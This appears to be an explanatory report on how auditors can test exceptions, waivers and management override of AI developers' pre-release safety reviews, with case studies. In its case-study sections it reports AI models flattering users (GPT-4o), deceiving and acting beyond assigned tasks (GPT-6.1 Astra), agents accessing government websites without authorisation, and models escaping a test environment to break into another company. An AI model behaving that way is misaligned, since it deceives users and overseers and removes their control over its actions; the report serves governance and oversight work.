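# Testing exceptions, waivers and management override of pre-deployment safety reviews

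## How AI companies review models before release

A pre-release safety review is the set of tests, reports and approvals that an AI developer's own rules, or the law, require before the developer releases a model. The models covered here are the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The companies that make them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are usually called frontier developers. All three accept that a capable enough model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack critical computer systems, and that it might escape its operators' control. During the review, the company looks for such abilities and decides whether its safeguards are good enough to release the model.

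Developers set out their rules in a safety framework, a public document that links model capabilities to the tests and safeguards they trigger. Anthropic issued the first in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), eleven other companies have followed. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on these frameworks for their own rules, so some of what was voluntary is now required by law.

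A launch here means any step that gives a new group of people access to a model, including public release, previews for chosen customers, tests with partners and wide use by the developer's own staff. All of these count because a model can do harm at any stage and because frameworks and laws treat the stages differently.

### From checkpoint to system card

Training produces a series of saved versions of a model, called checkpoints, and the review begins when the developer picks one as the candidate for release. Suppose a developer freezes its candidate on 1 June.

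A review begins with capability tests. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company issued in May 2026 to meet new legal duties, these tests have two layers. In the first, every model in scope takes tests that OpenAI can run at scale and that measure proxies for a dangerous ability. OpenAI sets in advance the score at which a model may have crossed a threshold. A low score can help rule the danger out. Because a high score does not prove the danger, OpenAI follows it with slower methods: red-teaming by human experts (deliberate attempts to draw harmful behaviour out of the model), consultations, and expensive evaluations by outsiders. It treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, since users will later find better tools and prompts. OpenAI then reaches what it calls a "holistic judgment". This judgement has no pass mark, so an auditor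 can check only that somebody made it, when they made it, and what evidence they had.

Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) states that the team building a model generally does its own manual red-teaming, unless the model is classed as high-risk. A central team independent of the product groups then does it instead. Because the risk label determines how independent the testing is, a wrong label can weaken a review even if nobody skips a step.

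The invented developer finishes testing on 12 June. Its safety team then spends three days writing a report on the results, the safeguards and the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. OpenAI commits to documenting, at this stage, why it finds the residual risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail. An advisory group reads the report and makes a recommendation on 17 June, and an executive decides on 18 June. The company launches the model on 22 June and publishes a system card, the safety report that accompanies the model, the same day. The order of these steps matters because each depends on the one before it.

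One weakness in this process is that developers often keep training a model while it is being tested, so the version they release may differ from the version tested. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) explicitly requires a full assessment of dangerous capabilities before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. A later version gets another full assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or material gains in performance, and Google also believes the change could materially undermine its earlier case for accepting the risk. To find out, Google runs lighter checks on checkpoints (saved versions of the model) at the end of each post-training run, the late phase of training that shapes how a model behaves. This is reasonable because repeating the full assessment for every small update would be impractical. For many launches, the proper record is therefore a short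 note explaining why no new assessment was necessary, and the absence of a full assessment does not by itself show an auditor that the review was bypassed.

### Who decides at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI divides the review among three bodies. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends the level and type of safeguards. OpenAI Leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI (2026) still described this framework in May as the foundation of its approach. Because the advisory group has no veto, leadership can reject its advice and release a model without breaching the process. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable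 levels, but OpenAI itself judges which levels are acceptable.

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the deployment plans that follow from it. They then promptly inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects directors of the company. However, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the assessment if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by marginal risk, the argument that its own models add little to the dangers other developers' models already pose. An auditor therefore needs to read the assessment's reasoning to know whose approval it required.

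Anthropic ties its reviews less closely to releases than the invented developer does. It publishes its main assessments, called Risk Reports, every three to six months rather than with each model. It adds a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. An ordinary launch may therefore rely on a report that is some months old. Anthropic also permits itself to depart from the safeguards a Risk Report describes, provided that it tracks noteworthy deviations and reports them afterwards, generally in the next Risk Report.

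The two officers can also be stricter than the policy requires. On 30 November 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace with development (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Such a pause does not by itself stop previews or internal use, which also count as launches here.

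Google DeepMind's approval process is the least clear of the three. Version 3.1 of its framework (April 2026) allows a model that has reached a tracked or critical capability level to go to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the residual risk acceptable, but it does not name that function. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) names the Launch Review forum, which approves Google DeepMind's model releases, and the AGI Futures Council, which includes senior managers and members of Alphabet's board. The forum is probably the function the framework refers to, but this is a guess. In Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI's staff complains that the governance section leaves open who is responsible for which decisions, who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree. Until the company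 specifies who is responsible, auditors cannot test whether the right person approved a launch.

Google's framework also exempts low-risk external deployments, such as access for a small number of trusted testers, from the capability assessment if the same governance function accepts the risk. Such a launch can comply with the framework without any test results, as long as the acceptance is recorded.

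The frameworks differ most on internal launches. OpenAI applies its *Frontier Governance Framework* to internal use in only some cases, for the risk that a model gets around the mechanisms meant to oversee it. Google requires its governance function to approve high-risk internal deployments when a model has reached a capability level for misalignment or for automating AI research. Anthropic allows itself 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has analysed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on the review before internal deployment. For some internal launches, the public framework may therefore impose no step that a company could skip, and an auditor will need the company's unpublished rules.

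The rules also change. Anthropic's policy went through five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so an auditor has to test each launch against the version in force on the launch date.

### What makes a review binding

Before 2026 a developer that broke its own framework risked bad publicity and not much else. California changed that. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, generally known by its bill number, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, as Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) records, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A committee of the California Assembly described the bill as very light-touch and much narrower than the one Newsom had vetoed the year before. The state does not license models or set a standard of safety for them. It requires each large developer to write a framework,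 publish it and comply with it. Tyler Johnston, founder of a watchdog called the Midas Project, gave Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, the gist: companies choose the rules, and then they have to follow them. (His group alleges that OpenAI has not; OpenAI is confident that it complies.)

The full set of duties falls on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Their frameworks must cover, among other things, how they review risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, and this provision brings the pre-release review itself within the law. The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report must summarise the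 assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The statute permits redactions, for instance to protect trade secrets or public safety, but provides no grace period for publishing the report. If the developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

Only the Attorney General can enforce these duties, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* gives as examples of violations failing to publish the framework, make the required disclosures or report critical safety incidents. The Act also protects whistleblowers. A million dollars is a small sum to a company of this size. The rule against materially false or misleading statements about compliance with one's own framework may matter more. A developer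 that skips a required test and then publishes a system card implying that it ran the full review may have committed two violations.

California's definition of deployment is narrower than the definition of a launch used here. It excludes access that a developer gives to third parties primarily so that they can help develop or evaluate the model. A partner test can therefore breach the developer's own rules without requiring a transparency report.

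In the European Union, the AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and providers can use the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet them. A signatory must give the EU's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it places a model on the market. Unlike California's transparency report, this report goes to the regulator, and the public may see only a summary. The full report may arrive up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company submits an interim report without delay, including its reasons for going ahead. A full report dated two weeks after a launch is therefore not in itself a violation, and the document to ask for is the interim report. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers under the Act up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover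 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A Model Report must also stay current. OpenAI has committed to deciding every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. It will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer under the Code.

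OpenAI and Anthropic each keep two safety documents, which raises the question of which one the law applies to. OpenAI has the *Preparedness Framework* for its own purposes and the *Frontier Governance Framework* for regulators. Anthropic has the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which it describes as voluntary, and a separate compliance framework, published shortly before SB 53 took effect. Google appears to rely on a single document, which Frontier Risk tentatively welcomes because it sees no need for the separation. A launch at OpenAI or Anthropic might violate the in-house document but not the regulatory one, in which case the company would have broken a promise but perhaps not the law. The distinction is not always clear, though, because OpenAI's regulatory document refers readers to an appendix of the *Preparedness Framework* for details of how it governs deployment. An auditor who finds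 a violation should therefore name the document and clause involved.

### Exceptions, waivers, overrules and bypasses

No framework can cover every launch in advance, and a company that never departed from its rules would probably have rules too loose to matter. It helps to define the terms for these departures early, because people inside companies use them interchangeably. The examples in the table come from one fictional developer that made 60 launches in a year.

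| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exception | A recorded, approved departure from a required review step for one launch | Before an update that changes only the model's speaking voice, the head of safety agrees in writing that it may skip the biology tests |
| Waiver | An exception that sets a requirement aside for a stated time or number of launches, and that the company can renew | For three months, updates to a small translation model need no outside red-teaming |
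| Overrule | A decision by someone with the authority to make it, taken against the reviewers' advice and recorded | The advisory group recommends two more weeks of testing; the chief executive releases the model on schedule and records the reasons |
| Bypass | A launch that skipped or shortened a required step without a valid exception | A product team opens a preview to customers on Monday, the required tests end on Thursday, and nobody has asked for an exception |
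| Management override | The use of seniority to get round a control that works for everyone else | The release system blocks any launch that lacks a safety report; a vice-president tells an engineer to mark the report as received |

The company lists its exceptions and waivers in an exception register. If the product team in the fourth example got a signature on the Friday, that would be an approval after the fact, and the Monday launch would still be a bypass.

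An overrule is nearly the opposite of an override. The chief executive in the example, who overrules, has the authority to decide and leaves a record of using it. The vice-president, who overrides, has no authority over the safety report and relies on the engineer's reluctance to refuse. After an overrule, the file is complete and includes the disagreement. An ordinary bypass leaves a gap in the file, while an override can leave a file that looks perfect.

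Real cases do not always fit the table. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy and published a short list of shortfalls, which remains on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). One was that its most recent evaluations had finished three days after the three-month interval ended. The company explained that the delay had produced better tests, judged the risk minimal and extended the interval to six months. This was a missed requirement, but "bypass" is too strong because the requirement concerned a testing schedule and not a particular launch. It was not an exception either, since Anthropic presented it as a failure to meet the letter of the policy and not as an approved departure. The longer interval may well be the better rule, but it applies only to later evaluations and does not make the late ones compliant.

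### Internal audit and the board

Anthropic found that lapse by reviewing itself. Large companies in other industries usually give such work to internal audit, an in-house unit that checks the company's controls and reports to the board, not to the managers it checks. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that AI developers should do the same. AI researchers often call any audit internal if the company's own staff perform it, but Schuett uses the term in its corporate governance sense, meaning a specific function with a fixed place in the organisation.

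The Three Lines Model divides risk management roles within a company among three groups, called lines. The first line makes and sells the product and is responsible for managing its risks. The second provides expertise and monitors and challenges the first. The third is internal audit, which is not directly involved in core operations and gives the board an independent view of whether the other two are working. At an AI developer, the team that ships the model would belong to the first line, and the safety and compliance teams broadly to the second.

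Reporting to the board matters more here than in most companies because the most senior executives at OpenAI and Anthropic make the final decision on a release. An employee who checks whether those executives approved a launch in time, and who also reports to them, is auditing their own superiors. Schuett's unit would instead report to the directors, typically through their audit committee, and could tell them if a decision came late or skipped a step. It could also take reports from whistleblowers.

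Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that it depends on auditors' ability to recognise bad practices. In the studies Schuett cites, internal audit is associated with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but these studies cover internal audit in general, not at frontier AI developers. The association may also partly reflect that well-run companies are more likely to set up internal audit units, so the argument from incentives seems stronger than the statistical evidence.

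In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) separate audits of the model, of the technical systems around it and of governance, which includes release gates, escalation and override controls. They judge governance the cheapest of the three to audit. Governance audits need little specialised tooling, cause little delay to releases, and produce findings that stay valid for longer, because decision rights change less often than models do. Model audits need scarce specialists, and their results become outdated as new attacks appear. A developer can therefore start checking whether its launches went through the required review without first hiring a team of machine-learning experts.

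The same paper puts major model releases at roughly one every 110 days, so an annual audit would cover about three of them at once. Gomez and colleagues therefore favour different audit frequencies for different controls. They also see advantages in a mixed team, with a chief audit executive inside the company and specialists from outside, which makes it easier to limit who sees sensitive material. The auditors need some of that material themselves, because policies and organisation charts show who should have approved a launch, but system logs are needed to establish when people first had access to the model.

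Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any frontier developer has an internal audit unit that examines its releases. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found plenty of outside testing of particular models and plenty of security certificates, but little evidence that assurance extended to governance or to compliance with safety frameworks. Internal audit is standard at listed companies, including Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, but this does not establish that their auditors examine model launches. Google's framework refers to "legal, compliance, and safety reviews", and OpenAI refers to continuing legal and compliance reviews. These all sound like second-line work, done by risk and compliance staff rather than internal auditors.

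Anthropic has promised the most. Its policy commits it to regular internal reviews of how it implements the policy and, about once a year, to hiring a third party to check whether it kept its main procedural commitments. By design, this check does not assess whether the company's decisions were good, so it resembles an audit of exceptions and bypasses. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how the company has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access like an employee's. These are real additions, but a yearly review by a firm the company hires differs from a permanent unit that answers to the directors.

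Gomez and colleagues read Commitment 8 of the European Code of Practice as requiring a signatory to assign responsibility for assessing its own risk processes and to report the results to its board or an equivalent body. The Code lets each company decide how to structure and staff that function, so a developer can meet the commitment without setting up the unit that Schuett proposes.

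## Legitimate overruling and illegitimate bypass

Auditors with access to the directors need a criterion for deciding which launches to report to them. They can't rely on whether anyone objected, because a launch that went ahead against the safety team's advice may have been proper, and one that drew no objections may have skipped a required test. They need to set the criterion before the audit starts, and preferably choose one that the executives they audit would accept in advance.

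### A test in six questions

When a company releases a model against its reviewers' advice, or without some part of the normal review, an auditor can ask:

1. Did the person who decided have the authority to do so?
2. Did the decision come before the launch?
3. Did that person see the reviewers' full advice?
4. Did that person write down the reasons?
5. Did the company put substitute safeguards in place?
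6. Did someone tell the board?

All six concern how the company reached its decision, not whether the decision was wise. Auditors seldom know more about biological weapons than the people who ran the biology tests, but they should be able to agree on whether a memo existed on 18 June even if they disagree about the model's dangers.

Authority to overrule a safety review has to come from a document, such as the safety framework or a board resolution, that covered that kind of decision on the date it was made, and seniority can't replace it. The auditor should also read the approval itself rather than rely on an executive's account of it, because approvals at OpenAI have reportedly been misstated.

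A sign-off given after launch is worth much less than one given before. Before launch, whoever signs off is choosing between launching and waiting. Afterwards, refusing means taking the product away from people who are using it, which is more expensive and more embarrassing.

The auditor asks whether the executive received the full advice because an objection can be lost unnoticed before it reaches the person deciding. If a product manager reduces a ten-page objection to "safety is broadly comfortable", the executive who approves the launch has not overruled the reviewers, because the executive does not know they objected. The auditor can check for this by comparing the report the reviewers submitted with the one the executive received. The reasons for the decision need to be recorded when it is made, since reasons written later tend to look better because the writer knows what happened.

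Substitute safeguards might include a smaller group of users, closer monitoring or a rehearsed way of withdrawing the model. An executive who thinks the reviewers have misjudged the risk can omit them if the written reasons explain why. The directors need not approve every overrule, but they should hear of each one soon enough to object.

If the executive lacked authority or did not make a decision before launch, the launch is a bypass, whatever else the file contains. If the executive never saw the advice or left no reasons, the company cannot show that an overrule took place, and the auditor should treat the launch as a bypass until better evidence turns up. Failing to add safeguards or tell the board does not invalidate an overrule, but the company should correct the defect.

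The invented developer's June launch shows what a good record would contain. On 17 June its advisory group recommends two more weeks of testing because the model did unexpectedly well on one set of hacking tasks. On 18 June the chief executive signs a memo with the group's full report attached. In it, the chief executive disagrees with the recommendation because the extra tests would use the same tasks and outside testers have already tried harder ones. The chief executive also names the result that would lead to the model's withdrawal, and the board gets a copy of the memo that afternoon. The model launches on 22 June. For the first month only existing business customers get access, and the security team reviews flagged sessions daily. An auditor would find the overrule only by comparing the recommendation with the decision, because every step happened in the right order and a check of the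 dates would not flag the launch.

A reckless chief executive could satisfy all six questions and still release something dangerous. An auditor who thinks the company has accepted too much risk can take the matter to the board, but as a disagreement about risk, not as a breach. The test need not be too slow for emergencies, because a two-line message from an authorised person, sent before the change, can answer most of the questions.

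### Why executives should decide, and why they should not

Reviewers work with proxies and safety margins, so they will sometimes object to a danger that does not exist. If every objection were binding, the company would withhold useful models for no benefit. Delay can also harm people. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested that coding model before release and used it to find new bugs in other people's software for responsible disclosure. If defenders get such a tool a month late, those bugs stay unpatched for another month. Reviewers are blamed for a harmful release but not for blocking a helpful one, which is a reason to expect too many objections. Someone has to weigh these considerations and be accountable for the decision. A board can dismiss a chief executive who chose badly, whereas a veto shared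 among several committees may leave nobody responsible.

The person who weighs everything also answers for revenue, and rivals are releasing models as well. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the watchdog group the Midas Project, that the problem is structural rather than a matter of bad character, because investors and suppliers of computing power will not go on funding a company whose safety promises keep costing it money. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not think that Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result, and he was explaining why the company had loosened its policy, so this is evidence of the pressure more than of its effects. It is still the most worrying point on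 this side of the argument, because such pressure affects the finding itself, and an executive has nothing to overrule if the reviewer finds no danger.

Executives who discount safety advice because it would disrupt the business also risk counting that disruption twice. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI expects its Safety Advisory Group to make recommendations that are as targeted and non-disruptive as possible, so the advisers have already allowed for disruption.

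Giving reviewers a veto would not obviously help, since the pressure would move to them. It seems better to leave the decision with the executive and send the record to people who did not make the decision, such as directors. Directors also care about revenue, but they have not promised anyone a launch date. OpenAI also commits to recording its advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material. This gives executives a reason to answer the advice properly, because they know colleagues can read it.

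### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the likely cause to several changes that had looked good separately but together probably weakened the main training signal that had kept flattery in check. One of these changes trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

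Before launch, automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in a trial liked it. OpenAI also has experienced staff spend time with each new model, a step it informally calls "vibe checks". But some of them reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and OpenAI's deployment process had no test for it. OpenAI considered withholding the update because of these impressions, but launched it because users had liked it.

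By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since said that the launch was a mistake.

The decision does well on only some of the six questions. It came before the launch, and whoever made it knew of the testers' doubts. But OpenAI identifies the decision-maker only as "we", so an outsider cannot check whether they had the authority to decide. OpenAI published its reasons on 2 May, after withdrawing the update, whereas an auditor would want a record dated no later than 24 April. The company watched early usage for two days and had an older version to fall back on. These were useful safeguards, but OpenAI does not present them as a response to the testers. Its account does not mention the board.

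On this evidence, the launch looks like a bad decision to overrule advice that had no formal standing, rather than a bypass. OpenAI's blocking safety evaluations dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. The company used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to stop a launch, and no rule required it to wait because a tester felt uneasy. The same decision on the same evidence deserves the same marks whether or not the model turns out badly, though an auditor who hears of a launch through a scandal will be tempted to search the file until a missing step appears.

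OpenAI then undertook to approve a model's behaviour explicitly at each launch and to treat deception, hallucination, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block one. It would block a launch on proxy measurements or qualitative signals even when user trials looked good. An executive now has to accept or overrule a tester's report that a model seems off. OpenAI had considered the April update fairly subtle and had not announced it in advance. It later concluded that no launch is "small", which weakens the case for exempting minor updates from review.

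### GPT-6.1 Astra

Deception, one of the blocking concerns on OpenAI's new list, helped to stop a launch in 2026. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, attributed the decision to what the company regarded as high levels of deception and to the model's willingness to go beyond its assigned task without checking back. According to Jain's statement in NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), the model had also become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

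Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, describes a company that was releasing models quickly, with three launches that month, and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra despite expecting it to be a major improvement at working without human help. So executives with full discretion can side with their reviewers even when that means giving up a model they value.

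But they had other reasons for caution that week. OpenAI had just paused training its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. AI executives were also due to meet President Trump in Washington the next day. The cancellation is therefore weaker evidence of how the company would treat the same findings without those pressures.

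The six questions barely apply to this case because nobody was overruled, but an auditor should still record it. If a company's reviewers object to ten launches and its chief executive overrules all ten, with an excellent memo each time, every launch passes the test even though the reviewers have no influence. An auditor would notice this pattern only by also counting the objections that succeeded.

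The auditor also needs to follow up on the file for a stopped launch. NPR calls the decision a delay, whereas Ray and Gangwar treat it as a cancellation. A delayed model will need a new decision based on new evidence. If a cancelled model returns under another name, the auditor should ask what has changed since the cancellation.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the meaning of a rule

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in the first week of February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its *Preparedness Framework*. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking evaluations and solved 80% of the attack scenarios on simulated networks, against 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model belonged in the High category, but applied the label because it could not rule this out.

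The dispute is over what the High label requires. A table in OpenAI's framework lists the risks at each level in one column and the safeguards in another. At High, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, for "large-scale internal deployment", and adds no further condition. But the risk column describes the danger of a model getting round OpenAI's own controls as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

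In the system card released with the model, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability and long-range autonomy occurred together, and it promised to make this explicit in a future version. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. It also acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use, which examines activity after the fact, could not prevent harm in the way a formal report on internal safeguards would require.

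The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The group said OpenAI had triggered the High threshold but did not appear to have put the required misalignment safeguards in place before deployment. It argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing", given how little the law requires. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

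OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, and said it was confident that it complied with frontier safety laws, including SB 53. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had completed the company's full testing and governance process and had not demonstrated long-range autonomy. That conclusion rested on proxy evaluations, which internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy and was working on better methods. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

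The Midas Project's reading fits the text better. The condition OpenAI relies on appears in the description of the risk but not in the requirement. The framework's entry for long-range autonomy also already calls for a misalignment report on any model that has such autonomy and a High rating in any category, so the cybersecurity requirement would add very little if it too depended on autonomy. OpenAI's reading is more persuasive as an account of the rule's purpose, because a model that cannot act alone for long is less likely to escape control.

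The evidence on autonomy is mixed. Irregular, an outside security company, found that GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in a test of its ability to plan and carry out multi-stage attacks. Yet OpenAI's analysis of its network tests pointed to improved long-horizon autonomy, and the government testers saw the model still producing new findings after tens of hours of work. OpenAI assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule this out, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it could not measure that robustly.

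Nolan returned to the dispute in July, after two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased system, escaped from a test environment and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. They reportedly operated on their own for days. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, Nolan (2026) quotes Johnston asking where the safeguards were now that a model clearly had long-range autonomy. The question is fair for the July models, but their autonomy does not establish what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

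OpenAI's February decision would have passed much of the test if OpenAI had called it an overruling. OpenAI published its reasons with the model, its advisers had taken part, and it had some monitoring in place. But OpenAI claimed that the rule had never applied, and the test's six questions only cover departures from a rule.

### Rules that change close to a launch

A company can avoid the need to overrule or bypass a safety review by changing the rule, either by rewriting its text or by announcing a narrower reading of it. A launch that would have needed an exception then no longer needs one, and nothing is entered in the exception register. Rule changes belong in a separate category because an auditor who checks the launch only against the rule in force on launch day will find nothing wrong.

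Companies sometimes need to change their rules, and OpenAI's framework contains a respectable procedure for one such case. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and acknowledge the change publicly, so that outsiders can see and criticise the decision.

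To tell ordinary maintenance of a rule from a change made to suit a launch, an auditor needs to know when the company chose the checkpoint, when the test results arrived, when the rule's new wording or interpretation first appeared in writing, and when the first launch took place.

| First written appearance of the new text or reading | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Before the company chose the checkpoint | An ordinary rule change; apply the new rule |
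| After the choice of checkpoint, before the results | Ask who requested the change and what results they expected |
| After the results, before the launch | Apply the old rule, treat the launch as a departure from it and ask the six questions |
| After the launch | Apply the old rule; a missing step is a bypass |

Dating a change of text is fairly easy. Inside the company, the auditor can use the document system's version history and the minutes recording the change's approval. For public documents, the auditor can use outside copies. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' policies, captured OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* page shortly after midnight UTC on 18 July and again on 21 July 2026. It published a hash of each version, a code computed from the content that changes if the content does. The two hashes differ, so the edit was made within those three days. The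 edit was trivial, as OpenAI had swapped one item in the reference section for another. Because differing hashes don't show whether a change matters, the auditor still has to read both versions. An outside tracker also cannot capture the company's unpublished rules.

A rule change shortly before a launch is, by itself, weak evidence that the two are connected. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dropped persuasion from the risks it covers, a change Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. That version was dated 15 April 2025. Nine days later, OpenAI began shipping the GPT-4o update that told people what they wanted to hear. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the update needed the change. The auditor has to ask whether the launch would have failed under the old text. If it would have passed anyway, the timing is probably a coincidence.

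A new interpretation of a rule is harder to date because no one may have written it down before the launch depended on it. The auditor should look for its earliest trace in messages, meeting notes or the reports on previous models, and should ask whether the company had ever applied the rule in a way that contradicts it. Gallagher describes a case at xAI, the developer of the Grok models. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that barred the deployment of any model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. If the exemption for coding models first appears after the score, the launch departed from the rule, but if a draft from before the test mentions it, xAI only worded the rule badly.

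An auditor of the GPT-5.3-Codex launch would try to establish when "recently" was. No earlier launch sets a precedent, because this was the first model OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity. The auditor would want the first message in which anyone at OpenAI stated the narrow reading, and the date on which the Safety Advisory Group received the hacking results. These may need to be compared with the start of large-scale internal deployment rather than the public release, because the disputed safeguards apply to internal deployment and OpenAI was already monitoring its own staff's use of Codex. If wide internal use of the new model began before anyone had written down the narrow reading, the reading came too late to authorise that use.

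In May 2026 OpenAI made its *Frontier Governance Framework* the document it is held to under the California statute. The new document describes the second cyber tier in terms close to the old High threshold, but its table of tiers lists no specific safeguards for that tier. OpenAI published this change openly, almost four months after the disputed February launch, so it does not look like a change made for one model, and it cannot justify that launch.

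## Financial-audit procedures against management override, applied to releases

An auditor relies on the company's records to check whether an executive had the authority to decide, decided in time and wrote down the reasons. An executive who gets round a control can often make those records look right, with a memo on file, an approval dated before the launch and a ticked box for the safety report. Financial auditors face the same problem, because the people who give them a company's accounts are also the people best placed to falsify them. They use a few routine procedures to deal with it, and most of these also apply to model releases, though some are less effective there.

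### Why auditors presume that override is possible

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies, sets out these procedures in its fraud standard, *AS 2401*. The PCAOB reasons that managers can override controls that appear to work well. For example, a rule that two people must sign every payment works against a clerk, who cannot order a colleague to sign, but not against a finance director, who can order both people to sign. Managers can override controls in so many ways that an auditor cannot conclude the risk is absent just because nothing looks suspicious.

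Auditors carry out the override procedures at every company, regardless of their past experience with it or their view of its managers' honesty. The PCAOB also warns them not to assume that managers are dishonest. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) subtitled its 2005 pamphlet on audit committees, *Management override of internal controls*, "the Achilles' heel of fraud prevention". Adding controls does not prevent override if one person can get round all of them. Audit committees are a sensible audience for the warning because they consist of directors, whom senior managers cannot order about.

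According to AS 2401, fraud generally involves pressure, an opportunity and a way of rationalising the act. All three can easily arise at an AI developer. A promised launch date creates pressure, and authority over the engineers who operate the release system creates an opportunity. The PCAOB describes managers who rationalise a misstatement as an aggressive but defensible reading of complicated rules, or as a temporary measure that they will correct when business improves. Managers at an AI developer could similarly tell themselves that the framework's wording arguably permits the launch, or that the tests will be finished next week anyway. The PCAOB adds that otherwise honest people can commit fraud under enough pressure, so an auditor can look for override without assuming that the managers are generally dishonest.

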